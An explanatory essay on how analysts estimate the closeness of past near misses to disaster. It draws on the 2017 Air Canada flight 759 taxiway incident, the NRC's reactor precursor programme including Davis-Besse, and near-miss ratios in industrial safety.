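# Estimating how close past near misses came to catastrophe

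## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe nearly happened?

A near miss is an event that caused no catastrophe but could have if a few more things had gone wrong. Catastrophes are rare and provide few cases to learn from, so engineers, historians, risk analysts and forecasters also study near misses. Some of them have estimated the probability that reactor faults, laboratory infections and the Cuban missile crisis would have ended in catastrophe. The ideas they rely on are easiest to see in a smaller event, the approach of Air Canada flight 759 to San Francisco in July 2017.

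### Flight 759

Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, an Airbus A320 from Toronto with 140 people aboard was descending towards San Francisco International Airport. The tower had cleared it to land on Runway 28R. The parallel runway to the left, 28L, was dark because the airport had closed it for construction. The pilots expected two lit runways and meant to land on the right-hand one. The two lit strips they saw were 28R and, to its right, Taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off, so the pilots lined up with the taxiway.

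In a 2018 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what followed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report, the crew radioed the tower at 11:55:45 p.m., at 300 ft, to say that they saw lights across the runway and to check that they could land. Seven seconds later the controller correctly answered that no one else was on 28R. The captain of the first waiting airliner then asked on the same frequency, "Where is that guy going?", when the Airbus was at 150 ft. At 11:56:03 it passed over that captain's airplane at 100 ft, and at about the same time the crew of the second airliner switched on its nose and landing-gear lights. Two seconds later the Air Canada crew pushed the throttles forward. The Airbus kept sinking for a moment, to a low of about 60 ft over the second airliner, and cleared the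 third at 200 ft. It circled and landed normally on 28R.

A precursor is an event that contains some, but not all, of the steps needed for an accident. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, treats a near miss as a precursor that lacks very little. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) suggests a stricter definition: a chain of events that one more event would have completed. A precursor that nobody would call a near miss occurred the same night. Four minutes before the Airbus arrived, a Boeing 737 landed on 28R, and its crew later told investigators that the taxiway had looked as if it could be a runway because of its lights. They were following a guidance signal and stayed on course.

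That signal was a barrier, meaning anything that would have stopped the chain of events, whether a device, a rule or a person's decision. Several barriers had already failed on Flight 759. The pilots did not remember the notice about the closed runway. They also missed the step in Air Canada's procedure that told them to tune the runway's landing signal as a backup. Flying's *Close Call at San Francisco Airport was Closer than Anyone Thought* reports that the controller, who was alone on duty in the tower, told investigators they had not realised that the Airbus was lined up with the taxiway. The crew's decision to climb away stopped the chain of events.

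### The reference moment, and how the steps multiply

We can't say how close flight 759 came to catastrophe without choosing a reference moment, the point in time from which we judge the chance of catastrophe. The estimate is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has already happened. Here it is the probability of a collision given how things stood at the reference moment.

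The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, uses a labyrinth to illustrate how chance depends on time. A walker enters at 11:00, tosses a coin at every fork and hopes to reach the centre by noon. At the entrance, the chance of success might be 42%. By 11:30 the walker has strayed and the chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45 the walker is near the centre and the chance is 78%. The walker arrives at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. Each figure is correct for its time. When people talk about the chance of an event without mentioning a time, they usually mean the chance at the start.

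For flight 759, suppose that a collision needed four steps in a row. The numbers are invented, to show the method.

- The crew lines up with the taxiway: 1 in 1,000.
- Given that, the crew does not notice in time unaided: 1 in 10.
- Given both, no warning from the ground turns the airplane away in time: 1 in 2.
- Given all three, the Airbus hits one of the waiting airliners: 9 in 10.

Out of a million such flights, a thousand would line up with the taxiway, 100 of those crews would fail to notice, 50 of the 100 would get no effective warning, and 45 of those would collide. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the same result, 45 in a million, or about 1 in 22,000. Moving the reference moment later removes the steps that have already happened and changes the odds of those that remain.

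| Reference moment | What still has to go wrong | Probability of collision (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from Toronto | All four steps | 0.000045, about 1 in 22,000 |
| Lined up with the taxiway, 3 nautical miles out | The last three steps: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.045, about 1 in 22 |
| Over the first airliner at 100 ft, before the crew adds power | The last three steps, with seconds left: 0.33 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.24, about 1 in 4 |
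| Past the fourth airliner, climbing | Nothing on this approach | Practically zero |

Two of the probabilities in the third row are higher than before because the crew has used up most of the time it had to notice the problem, and any warning would have to work almost at once. Someone who says the flight had a 1 in 22,000 chance of disaster may therefore not disagree with someone who says 1 in 4.

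The probability of each step must be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. KQED (2018) reported that the hour felt like 3 a.m. to the pilots. Fatigue that keeps a crew from noticing its mistake may also slow its response to a warning. If so, the third step is more likely than 1 in 2, perhaps 8 in 10, and the probability from three miles out rises from 1 in 22 to 1 in 14. An estimate that used the 1 in 2 from rested crews would then be too low. Nuclear engineers draw the steps as an event tree, a diagram of the possible next steps with a probability on each branch, and take many of the probabilities from equipment records.

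### Three things "close" can mean

At the NTSB's hearing in September 2018 its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said that the flight could not have come "literally or figuratively any closer" to a major disaster. The columnist of AVweb's *Disaster Averted! Or Not?* had at first reacted the other way. Pilots make mistakes, checks exist to catch them, and these checks worked; on that standard, stopping at a red light is a disaster averted too. (Then the columnist listened to the tower recording and was shaken.)

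Landsberg and the columnist could agree on every fact and still disagree about how close the airplane came to crashing, because "close" can mean a small physical margin, few remaining barriers, or a high probability. Ten feet of air is a small margin, and few barriers remain when safety depends on a crew's last-second decision with little to back it up. Neither fact is enough to determine how often an airplane in that position would have crashed.

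The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires European aviation authorities to score an occurrence by how close it came to the worst likely accident, whatever its actual outcome. The regulation lists eight barriers with weights. The scorer adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of any working barriers that would have come after it, and ignores earlier barriers. The score for flight 759, for example, would depend on which barrier the scorer thinks stopped the event. If the scorer calls the climb a "late recovery", it has a weight of 1, and "protections", a category that includes providence, can add 1 more. This puts the flight in the band next to an actual accident. If the scorer instead chooses the pilots' "situational awareness", with a weight of 2, and counts late recovery and protections as remaining barriers, the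 total is 4 and the flight moves one band further away. Each band changes the regulation's numerical risk value tenfold, by convention, so the choice of label alone would change the flight's risk value by a factor of ten. The score reflects how much defence was left, and treating it as a probability would require data on how often each defence fails.

A case from Corcoran shows that the three meanings can give different answers. In the mid-1990s a steam pipe broke at Unit 2 of the Millstone nuclear plant, and it hurt nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. The physical margin may have been wide, since the workers were somewhere else. No barrier protected them, since no device, rule or decision had moved them out of the way. The probability of harm depends on how much of the day they spent beside the pipe. A break at a random moment in an eight-hour shift would have caught them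 7 times in 8 if they worked there for seven hours, but only about once in a hundred if they walked past for five minutes.

Road traffic shows how a safety margin can mislead. Safety engineers often use time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their current speeds. It is infinite whenever the car behind is no faster than the one in front. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) calculated that 14.4% of the moments counted as safe by this measure, at a threshold of 1.25 seconds, would still have ended in contact if the leading car had braked. Drivers in front seldom brake at any given moment, so the probability of a crash at such a moment is far below 14.4%.

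Intuition does not distinguish between these meanings. *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss* (Dessalles, 2011) reports an experiment in which 89 people saw a series of lotteries where a moving dot stopped just outside a winning zone, and ranked how disappointed the loser would be. The rankings varied between lotteries with identical odds, and distance from the winning zone did not fully explain them. People may judge escapes from disaster differently from missed prizes, but the result is a reason to distrust the feeling that something was close as a measure of how likely it was.

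### Chance, credence and Bayes' rule

"Probability" can mean chance, which is how likely something was in the world, or credence, which is how confident a person is given their evidence. Lewis illustrates the difference with a fair coin tossed at noon. If you learn in the afternoon that it landed heads, your credence in heads rises to nearly 100%, but the chance of heads just before noon was still 50%. Similarly, knowing that flight 759 hit nothing does not make the chance of a collision at 100 ft zero.

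Usually nobody knows the chance, and people spread their credence over several possible values. In Lewis's example, someone is 27% confident that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. Weighting each chance by the confidence in it gives an overall credence in heads of 62%. Most figures for historical near misses are weighted averages of this kind. Philosophers dispute whether a pilot's or a president's decision even has a chance in the way that a coin toss does.

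Bayes' rule is a method for updating a credence on new evidence: multiply the prior plausibility of each explanation by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true, then compare the results. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that crews in flight 759's position break off in time 99 times in 100, or only 50 times in 100. The analyst's credence in failure is then the average of 1% and 50%, about 25%. The analyst then learns that this crew did break off. That result had a 99% probability if crews are reliable and 50% if they are not, so the analyst should now favour reliable crews by about two to one. Credence in failure for such a crew falls to about 17%. The safe outcome is evidence that the danger was smaller than the analyst had thought, but a single safe outcome is weak evidence. Learning the outcome changes only the analyst's credence, not the actual chance of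 failure that night.

### Doubt about what happened, and about what would have followed

Some of the uncertainty about flight 759 is about what happened. The first official estimate, from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, was that the Airbus had passed 100 ft above the first two airliners (Los Angeles Times, 2017). After investigators released data from the flight recorder, AVweb's *Air Canada Flight Misses By Four Feet* put the gap at potentially four feet. By the 2018 hearing, NTSB staff had settled on 10 to 20 ft. KQED's report places that gap over the first airliner, but it was more likely over the second, where the Airbus was lowest. These estimates differ by up to a factor of 25.

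Accounts of which barrier worked also changed. In its first statement, quoted by Calfas (2017), the regulator credited the controller with sending the jet around. Flight data later showed that the Airbus had already begun to climb when the controller spoke, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Releases Update on Approach to SFO Taxiway Incident*. It remains unclear whether the other pilots' radio call and lights prompted the climb. The Air Canada pilots said they had never seen the airplanes and that something looked wrong. The cockpit voice recording might have settled the question, but the recorder had overwritten it before the NTSB learned of the incident.

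A better recording would not have settled what would have happened next. Brink's *The Worst-Case Scenario Is the Insurer's Best Tool*, an essay that urges insurers to study downward counterfactuals (imagined versions of a past event with a worse outcome), says disaster was "a mere five seconds" away. The arithmetic is reasonable. The Airbus lost 200 ft in the 18 seconds before it passed over the first airliner, about 11 ft a second, and at that rate it would have fallen 60 ft in a little over five seconds. But the claim assumes that nobody would have acted during those seconds. The controller did act, ordering a go-around about two seconds after the crew added power. No recording could show whether a crew that had noticed nothing would have obeyed at once, or whether the Airbus would then have cleared the third airliner, though simulator trials could narrow the range of answers.

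What actually happened is still evidence about what would have happened in an imagined alternative, because the two share so much. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a 90% probability of surviving in the real world and a 90% probability of surviving in an alternative one. If the probability of surviving in both is 89%, then a patient who in fact survived would also have survived in the alternative with probability 0.89 ÷ 0.90, or about 99%. Similarly, a crew that noticed something wrong on the real night would probably have noticed it on a slightly different night, such as one on which the captain of the first airliner said nothing. This lowers the estimate of danger by an amount that depends on the joint probability, the 89% in the example. Nobody can observe that figure, because each patient or crew experiences only one of the two worlds. An analyst has to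 assume it or argue for it from similar cases, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can test the result.

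## How do engineers calculate how close an accident came?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, has had a standing procedure for making such assumptions since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme uses the most developed method for judging near misses. Analysts take a fault that occurred at a plant and calculate the conditional core damage probability, the probability that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core.

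Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. If water stops carrying that heat away, the fuel overheats and may melt. A reinforced concrete containment building stands between the reactor and the outside, so core damage is not yet a public catastrophe. The programme's figures give the chance of core damage but not the chance that radioactivity escapes.

The method came from the first large risk assessment of commercial reactors, published by the NRC in 1975, which used event trees to study hypothetical accidents. In 1978 a review group recommended that the NRC analyse real events in the same way. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that summer the NRC set up a programme to do this. Sattison (2004) recalls in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the accident determined the programme's main question, which was how close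 other events had come to core damage. For the first report, analysts went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors.

### From an event report to a probability

US law requires plant owners to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC has inspectors at every plant who would notice an omission. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, screens the reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the laboratory looks for events such as a loss of outside power, a failed safety system or an emergency shutdown with complications, and for anything else an experienced reader thinks could have led to core damage. This screening eliminates about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst then examines the rest, and can often dismiss a report with a quick calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions.

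The analyst examines each remaining event using the NRC's computer model of the plant where it happened. The model contains event trees for upsets such as a loss of power, and fault trees, which show the combinations of broken parts that would disable each safety system. The analyst locates the real event in these trees and adds anything that mattered but is missing from the model.

The analyst then sets the probability of the upset to 1, because it happened. Equipment that failed also gets a failure probability of 1, unless the crew could have repaired it in time. Everything else keeps its usual failure probability, including equipment that worked on the day. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program Summary Description* (2008) calls this a "failure memory" approach. The software multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage and adds the results.

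Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and the reactor shuts down. Two backup generators can run the electric cooling pumps. If neither works, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can cool the reactor instead, and if that fails too, the crew may still restore cooling in time. In this invented example, the probability of failure is 0.02 for both generators together, 0.05 for the steam pump and 0.1 for the crew's attempt at recovery. The second column of probabilities shows the same storm at a plant where one generator is already broken, which raises the probability of having no generator to 0.2.

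| What happens after outside power is lost | Both generators sound | One generator already broken |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| No generator, but the steam pump works | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| No generator or steam pump, but the crew restores cooling | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0009 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Nothing works and the core is damaged | 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 |

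At both plants, the most likely outcome is that a generator runs and nobody is hurt. But the conditional core damage probability is ten times higher at the second plant because it had less backup.

The result differs a little from the chance at a reference moment. Suppose both generators seem sound when the power fails, but one then fails to start and the other runs. The chance of core damage was 1 in 10,000 when the power failed and close to zero once the second generator was running steadily. The programme's analyst calculates 1 in 1,000, deliberately counting the failure and ignoring the success. An analyst who counted every success as certain would find that no past event had ever been dangerous. Ignoring the success loses little information about equipment, since one good start adds almost nothing to what the NRC already knows from years of test records. It loses more information about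 people, because a crew's good handling of one emergency is some evidence that it would handle a similar one well.

### Faults that lay undetected

Often nothing goes wrong at the time. A test shows that a generator would not have started, and the owner works out that it had been broken for three months. No upset occurred, so the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the period in which it existed:

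ΔCDP = CCDP − CDP

CDP is the probability of core damage over that period with the plant in its normal state. CCDP is the conditional probability of core damage over the same period, given the fault. The difference, ΔCDP, is the increase due to the fault.

Suppose the plant in the example loses outside power about once in 25 years, which makes the probability 0.01 in any three months. With working generators, the probability of core damage from this cause is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million. With one generator broken, it is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, an increase of 9 in a million. If the owner had found the fault after a week, the increase would have been about 0.7 in a million. The same broken generator scores 1 in 1,000 if a storm cuts outside power and 9 in a million if none does. The first figure assumes that power has been lost, while the second covers three months in which it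 might or might not have been. Analysts count at most one year of exposure. If a shutdown and an older fault coincide, they do both calculations and publish the higher result.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, an event is a precursor if its value is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC must report significant precursors to Congress. When a reactor has shut down, the event must also score higher than a simple loss of the plant's normal cooling would, a threshold that varies by plant. In 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million and did not count, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 scored 4 in a million and did count. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on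 the NRC's thresholds.

### What the method gives for real events

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors between 1969 and 2002. The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident because that core was damaged. The highest estimated probability of core damage, 4 in 10, is for a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling, and its operators cooled the reactor by opening relief valves and running pumps normally used for other purposes. The second highest, 3 in 10, is for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California. A failed power supply for instruments led to a loss of the normal water supply to the steam generator, which carries heat away from the reactor. Faulty readings showed that the steam generator still held enough water, so the operators were slow to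 open the emergency supply, and the generator boiled dry.

An event during a storm at the Catawba plant in South Carolina in February 1996 was closer to the worked example. A transformer shorted out and Unit 2 lost outside power. One of its emergency generators could not feed its circuits until operators closed a breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The published value is 2 in 1,000.

The older values are less reliable because analysts used simplified calculations until 1992, and the NRC accepts that these may have overstated some risks. A value of 4 in 10 still leaves little doubt that Browns Ferry was extremely dangerous, but the difference between 3 in 10 and 4 in 10 means little.

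### Davis-Besse, 2002

The last event on the list happened at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. In February 2002 its owner found leaks in three of the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. On March 5, workers repairing the nozzles discovered by chance a hole in the vessel's lid. The US Energy Department's note *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives its area as about 20 to 30 square inches. Acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than 6 inches of steel, and the reactor's water was held back only by a stainless steel lining that nobody had designed for that purpose. According to the campaign group NIRS, the lining was 3/16 of an inch thick and had bulged under a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

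If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its cooling water. Emergency pumps would have replaced it, at first from a tank and later from a sump that collects the spilled water. But debris could have clogged the sump, and the high-pressure pumps might have broken down while drawing from it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Cracking of Control Rod Drive Mechanism Nozzles* (2005) assessed the three problems together and put the increase in core damage probability at 6 in 1,000. NRC inspectors normally rate each of an owner's failings separately, which would have missed much of the danger, because a burst lining is far worse when the equipment meant to cope with it is also defective.

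The figure of 6 in 1,000 covers the year before the discovery, as the NRC explained when it released a preliminary version with the same result. It does not give the probability of disaster had the hole gone unnoticed. NRC laboratory tests on similar materials suggested that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months, according to *Possible Ohio nuclear disaster could've been worst in U.S. history, paper reports*, a press report republished by *Electricity Forum*. This is a second-hand account, so the range is only a rough guide. If it is right, and the crew had restarted the reactor without finding the hole, the lining would probably have burst within about a year. The sump and the pumps would then have had to work to keep the core cool. In that downward counterfactual, the probability of core damage is much higher than 6 in 1,000. This does not contradict the published value,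 which measures a different risk.

The choice of period also helps explain why sources disagree on the event's rank. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island. By the programme's values, four events since Three Mile Island rank above it, including a 1985 loss of cooling water at Davis-Besse itself, at 1 in 100. The GAO's judgement makes sense if seriousness depends on the state of a barrier that engineers had never expected to fail. The programme instead measures the probability of core damage over a fixed period, and it allows for every defence that was still in place.

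### Recent results

Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports issued in 2024. Screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Nine of those crossed the threshold for a precursor, and an inspection added a tenth. Six of the ten involved trouble with an emergency generator or its ventilation. For eight of the ten, the NRC relied on its inspectors' colour-coded ratings. Most of these were "white", which means between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. For a typical recent precursor, outsiders will often find only a tenfold range instead of an exact probability.

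From 2015 to 2024 the programme recorded 74 precursors, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk that Hunter calculates for all 74, so an error in valuing either one would change that total more than errors in dozens of the others. Adding up the values to get an accident rate also raises other problems.

The NRC released the 2025 edition of the annual report in June 2026. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), released the same month, listed no event at a commercial nuclear plant. That report must include any significant precursors, so there were none in the year to September 2025.

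### Faults that the model leaves out

A model can assign probabilities only to the accident paths that analysts have included in it. The first event trees started from only four kinds of upset. For many years the programme's reports listed events that looked serious but that analysts found impractical to evaluate. According to Sattison, there were 53 of these in 1990 and only 28 precursors. By 1997 the number of unevaluated events had fallen to zero. NRC staff added earthquakes to all the plant models by the end of 2017 and high winds in 2020. As of July 2024, most models still lacked fires and floods that start inside the plant, although a fire inside a plant produced the highest value in the programme's history.

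The NRC deals with gaps in its models in two ways. First, analysts supplement the models. They build a special model for an unusual event, and when they assess a hidden fault at a plant whose model omits fires, they consult the owner's fire study and judge whether fire would push the calculated value over the threshold. Second, they use real events to find the gaps. Sattison argues that if analysts cannot place a noteworthy event anywhere in a model's trees, the trees may be inadequate, and analysts can then improve them. This is a useful check on the models, but it works only after someone has discovered the fault.

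Davis-Besse shows how much that can matter. In 2001 NRC staff used a risk estimate to decide whether the plant could keep running for a few more weeks before an inspection of its nozzles. GAO later called the estimate flawed and too low, and gave it as 5 in 100,000 per year. The NRC (2004) replied that the correct figure was in the millionths. Even GAO's version is 120 times smaller than the 6 in 1,000 that the NRC calculated afterwards. The figures measure different things. The staff had considered the danger that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the lid, while the later analysis covered a hole in the lid, the sump and the pumps. Most of the gap comes from what nobody knew in 2001, so better failure rates for nozzles would not have closed it.

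Analysts also publish a range around each value, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The range reflects uncertainty about the probabilities in the model but not about paths missing from the trees, so the true uncertainty is wider.

### Shared causes

Backups protect less than they seem to when one cause can disable them all. In the worked example, if each generator fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. But bad fuel or a botched repair could stop both, so after the first has failed, the probability that the second fails might be 0.2. Both then fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the time, the figure in the table. For the same reason, a broken generator is worse than one that is out for routine maintenance. Maintenance is no reason to suspect the other generator, so its failure probability stays at 0.1 and the probability of core damage is 1 in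 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

Such a failure happened at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in 1975, when resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. If three pumps each failed independently one time in a hundred, all three would fail together once in a million attempts. The programme's value for Kewaunee is 3 in 100. At Salem in New Jersey in February 1983, both breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically jammed in the same way. An operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. The same thing happened again three days later.

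The NRC responds by estimating the rate of shared failures from data. By 2008 its database included shared failures in 42 types of component. But these failures are rare, so the estimates depend on a small number of cases from many plants, and a plant with unusually poor maintenance may have a higher rate than average.

Unrelated faults can also overlap in time. Analysts search a plant's other reports, going back at most a year, for anything that was out of service at the same moment. Owners do not usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several, so some overlaps do not appear in those reports. Analysts try to find them by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional staff. Any they miss make the published value too low.

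### What the crew would have done

Human action is the most uncertain part of the calculation. In the example of the plant with a broken generator, the result is 1 in 1,000 if recovery fails one time in ten, 5 in 1,000 if it fails half the time, and 1 in 10,000 if it fails one time in a hundred. Nobody has a long record of crews in exactly that situation to show which number is right. The NRC acknowledged in 2008 that analysts, operators and maintenance staff disagree about the likelihood of recovery from particular failures.

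In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and let coolant escape. The programme's value for the event is 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators took more than two hours to realise it. The accident suggests that the probability of a crew misreading a stuck valve deserved more attention than the probability of the valve sticking, though it does not prove that 1 in 1,000 was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

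To make the estimates more consistent, analysts use a standard three-page worksheet to rate the conditions under which people would be working, and turn the ratings into a probability of error. This makes it easier to compare events, but two analysts who get the same answer could still both be wrong. Analysts also rerun important cases with different assumptions.

### When the owner disagrees

Plant owners have reason to argue for a lower value. Suppose the owner in the example points out that the plant also had a spare pump with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the analyst accepts this, the value falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the event no longer has to be reported to Congress.

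Since 2024 the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's owner for a 30-day review. Before that, only events of 1 in 10,000 or higher were sent for formal comment. An owner who wants credit for a spare pump must document that it existed at the time, that written procedures covered its use, that the operators had trained on it and that they would have had enough time to use it. Equipment installed afterwards does not count. Owners can rerun the calculation with the NRC's model of their plant, and the final analysis is public. These rules make it hard for an owner to get a value lowered without evidence, but they may also make the value too high when a resourceful crew would have improvised.

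A failure can count as a precursor even if regulators don't blame the plant's owner for it. After an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC first attributed the failure to a shortcoming by the owner. It withdrew that finding after reviewing the owner's evaluation, leaving only a minor violation that it could not link directly to the failure. According to Hunter, an NRC analysis still put the risk at 1 in 100,000 for Unit 1 and 5 in a million for Unit 2, so both remained precursors.

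## Can a record of near misses show how often disasters will happen?

A conditional probability describes one event. To estimate how often disasters will happen, an analyst has to combine many events into a rate:

disasters per year = near misses per year × probability that a near miss becomes a disaster

Anyone with good records can count near misses, but the probability that a near miss will become a disaster is much harder to find. The main methods differ in how they estimate it.

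### Heinrich's triangle

The oldest method assumes a constant ratio of near misses to disasters. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries occur for every major injury. Safety managers draw the three numbers as layers of a triangle. If the ratio were constant, a factory with 600 near misses a year should expect two major injuries, and could prevent one by halving its near misses. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio against them.

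In the steel industry, the ratio of injuries to deaths depends heavily on the kind of accident. According to worldsteel's *Safety and health in the steel industry data report 2025* (2025), which covers the members of a global trade association, gassing caused about two injuries that led to lost working time for every death between 2005 and 2024, while slips, trips and falls caused 749. Slips, trips and falls made up about a sixth of the injuries in these figures but only 6 of about 1,900 deaths. A steelworks that prevented all of them could therefore cut its injury count by about a sixth and barely change the risk of a death.

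The ratio of near misses to deaths for the whole industry also changes from year to year. The association's members reported 195,767 near misses and 61 deaths in 2024, about 3,200 to one. worldsteel's *Safety and health in the steel industry* (2026) gives 147,157 near misses and 70 deaths for 2025, about 2,100 to one. Applying the 2024 ratio to the 2025 near misses gives an estimate of 46 deaths. Workers may have had fewer near misses in 2025, or they may have reported fewer of them.

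Other fields give similar results. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the proportions of minor and severe outcomes varied widely in emergency department records and studies of medication errors, and changed systematically in British road accident data. One reason is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious nonfatal ones and found that the two groups differed in type and contributing factors. A former safety director at General Motors said in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that the hazards killing workers there had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in the injury reports.

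Near misses still carry some information. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, followed 27,466 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Each extra near miss at a mine in one year was associated with an 8% higher probability of a fatal accident there in the next. Adjusting for hours worked reduced the increase to 2%, because mines with more workers have more incidents of every kind. Roof falls made up 73% of the near misses but only 9% of the deaths, while haulage vehicles and conveyors caused 29% of the deaths and fewer than 1% of the near misses. Part of the mismatch comes from the reporting rules, which require mines to report every unplanned roof fall but do not list a truck that narrowly misses a miner.

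### Adding up reactor precursors

The NRC's precursor programme does not need a constant ratio because it gives each event its own conditional core damage probability. An analyst can add these values and divide by the reactor-years of operation, where one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year:

core damage accidents per reactor-year ≈ sum of the values ÷ reactor-years

Suppose a group of plants runs for 1,000 reactor-years and has one precursor valued at 1 in 100, five at 1 in 1,000 and forty at 1 in 10,000. The values add up to 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.019, which gives a rate of about 1 in 53,000 per reactor-year. The worst event accounts for more than half of the total.

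The simple sum is also too high, because it counts the same route to an accident more than once. In an invented example, core damage needs two things in the same year. One is a loss of outside power, which happens in 1 year in 10. The other is a set of broken backups, which happens in 1 year in 100. If the two are independent, the true accident rate is 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 reactor-years, the plants would on average produce these events:

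| What happens in a year | Number of years | Value of each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power fails, backups work | 9,900 | 0.01 | 99 |
| Backups broken, power stays on | 900 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Both happen and the core is damaged | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | | | 289 |

Each row alone gives roughly the right number of accidents, which is 100, but the rows add up to 289, nearly three times the true number. If the route had three steps instead of two, the sum could be up to seven times the true number. An analyst can avoid this overcounting by using only one kind of step. Counting all 10,000 power failures at 0.01 each, whatever happened next, gives exactly 100.

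The NRC gave the Three Mile Island accident a value of 1, but Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the same circumstances would not have damaged the core every time, because the stuck valve could have closed. The accident alone adds 2.3 in 10,000 to their estimate for the whole history of US reactors, more than their total for the years since.

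In the early 1990s Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens, Vicki Bier, and Lee Abramson proposed alternative formulas, which combine the event records differently and are intended to reduce the upward bias. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* applied all three, along with the simple sum, to US precursors from 1990 to 1993. The comparison could show how far the formulas' results differed, but not which was closest to the true accident rate, which nobody knows. The case for correcting the sum therefore rests on theory, as in the table above.

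The sum can also be too low if it leaves out or undervalues some precursors. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

### Comparing the sums with real accidents

| Basis of the estimate | Reactors and period | Core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Precursors (Sattison) | US, 1969–1979 | 23 |
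| Precursors (Sattison) | US, 1980–1981 | 1.6 |
| Precursors (Wheatley and colleagues) | US, since 1980 | about 1 |
| Accidents that occurred (Wheatley and colleagues) | World, to 2018 | 3.3 |

The last row is based on five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima Daiichi. With so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 10 per 10,000 reactor-years. The count is debatable because one tsunami destroyed all three Fukushima units, and treating them as a single accident lowers the rate to 2 per 10,000 reactor-years. The same tsunami flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where one of four outside power lines survived and the operators kept control. Wheatley and colleagues call Daini a true near miss.

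These figures can rule out some rates. Safety studies often quote an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a good modern plant. If that had been the worldwide average, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.15, and the chance of three separate disasters would have been about 1 in 2,000. The rate may still be right for some plants today.

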